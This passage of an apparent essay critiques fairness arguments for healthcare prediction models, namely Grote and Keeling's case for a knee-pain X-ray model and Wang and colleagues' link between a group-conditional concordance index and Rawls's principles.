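*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) gives a different defence of models that work better for disadvantaged groups. It discusses a model by Pierson and colleagues that predicts knee pain from X-rays. The standard grading system dates from the 1960s and was developed on White British patients. It explains only a small part of why Black and poorer patients in the US report more pain. Pierson and colleagues trained their model on a more diverse group, using the patients' own reports of pain, and it explained much more of the difference.

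Grote and Keeling suppose, without direct evidence, that this model is more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. It would then be unfair by the usual group metrics. They argue that fairness should be judged by the final decision, which a doctor makes with the model's help. Doctors often undertreat Black patients' pain, so a model that is more accurate for these patients might offset some of that bias.

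The argument requires evidence about what doctors do with the predictions, which a group metric doesn't provide. Grote and Keeling cite an experiment in which people using an algorithm to assess defendants rated Black defendants as higher risk and White defendants as lower risk. Doctors might introduce a similar bias even when a model satisfies every group metric.

### Do rank metrics meet Rawls's principles?

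Wang and colleagues connect their group-conditional concordance index to two principles from Rawls. They relate fair equality of opportunity to whether patients with similar clinical need have a similar chance of a correct ranking, whatever their group. They relate the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, to whether the most severely ill patients come first.

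The link to equality of opportunity is plausible, although Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society. The cross-group gap doesn't test equality of opportunity very well, because it ranks the two groups against different sets of patients. Pairwise ranking fairness ranks both groups against the same set, so it would be a better test.

The link to the difference principle is weaker. The ordinary concordance index is already higher when a model ranks the patients with the earliest events first, whichever group they belong to. Measuring the gap between groups adds a test of equality, which is a different distributive standard from Rawls's.

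The two patterns conflict in their own stroke models. The Cox model ranked pairs more accurately than the accelerated failure time model in all four combinations of Black and White patients, but its cross-group gap was larger (0.213 versus 0.176). Choosing the model with the smaller gap would mean choosing the one that ranks every combination less accurately, which is another case of leveling down. The difference principle would favor the Cox model, because its lowest value was higher (0.622 versus 0.570).

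Wang and colleagues also argue that demographic parity violates the difference principle when a disease is more common in one group, because it doesn't put the sickest people first. This is convincing if illness is the disadvantage, but less so if the disadvantage is poor access to care, since the records may then understate how ill some people are. Reporting the lowest of the four values beside the gap would bring their metric closer to the difference principle and require no extra data.
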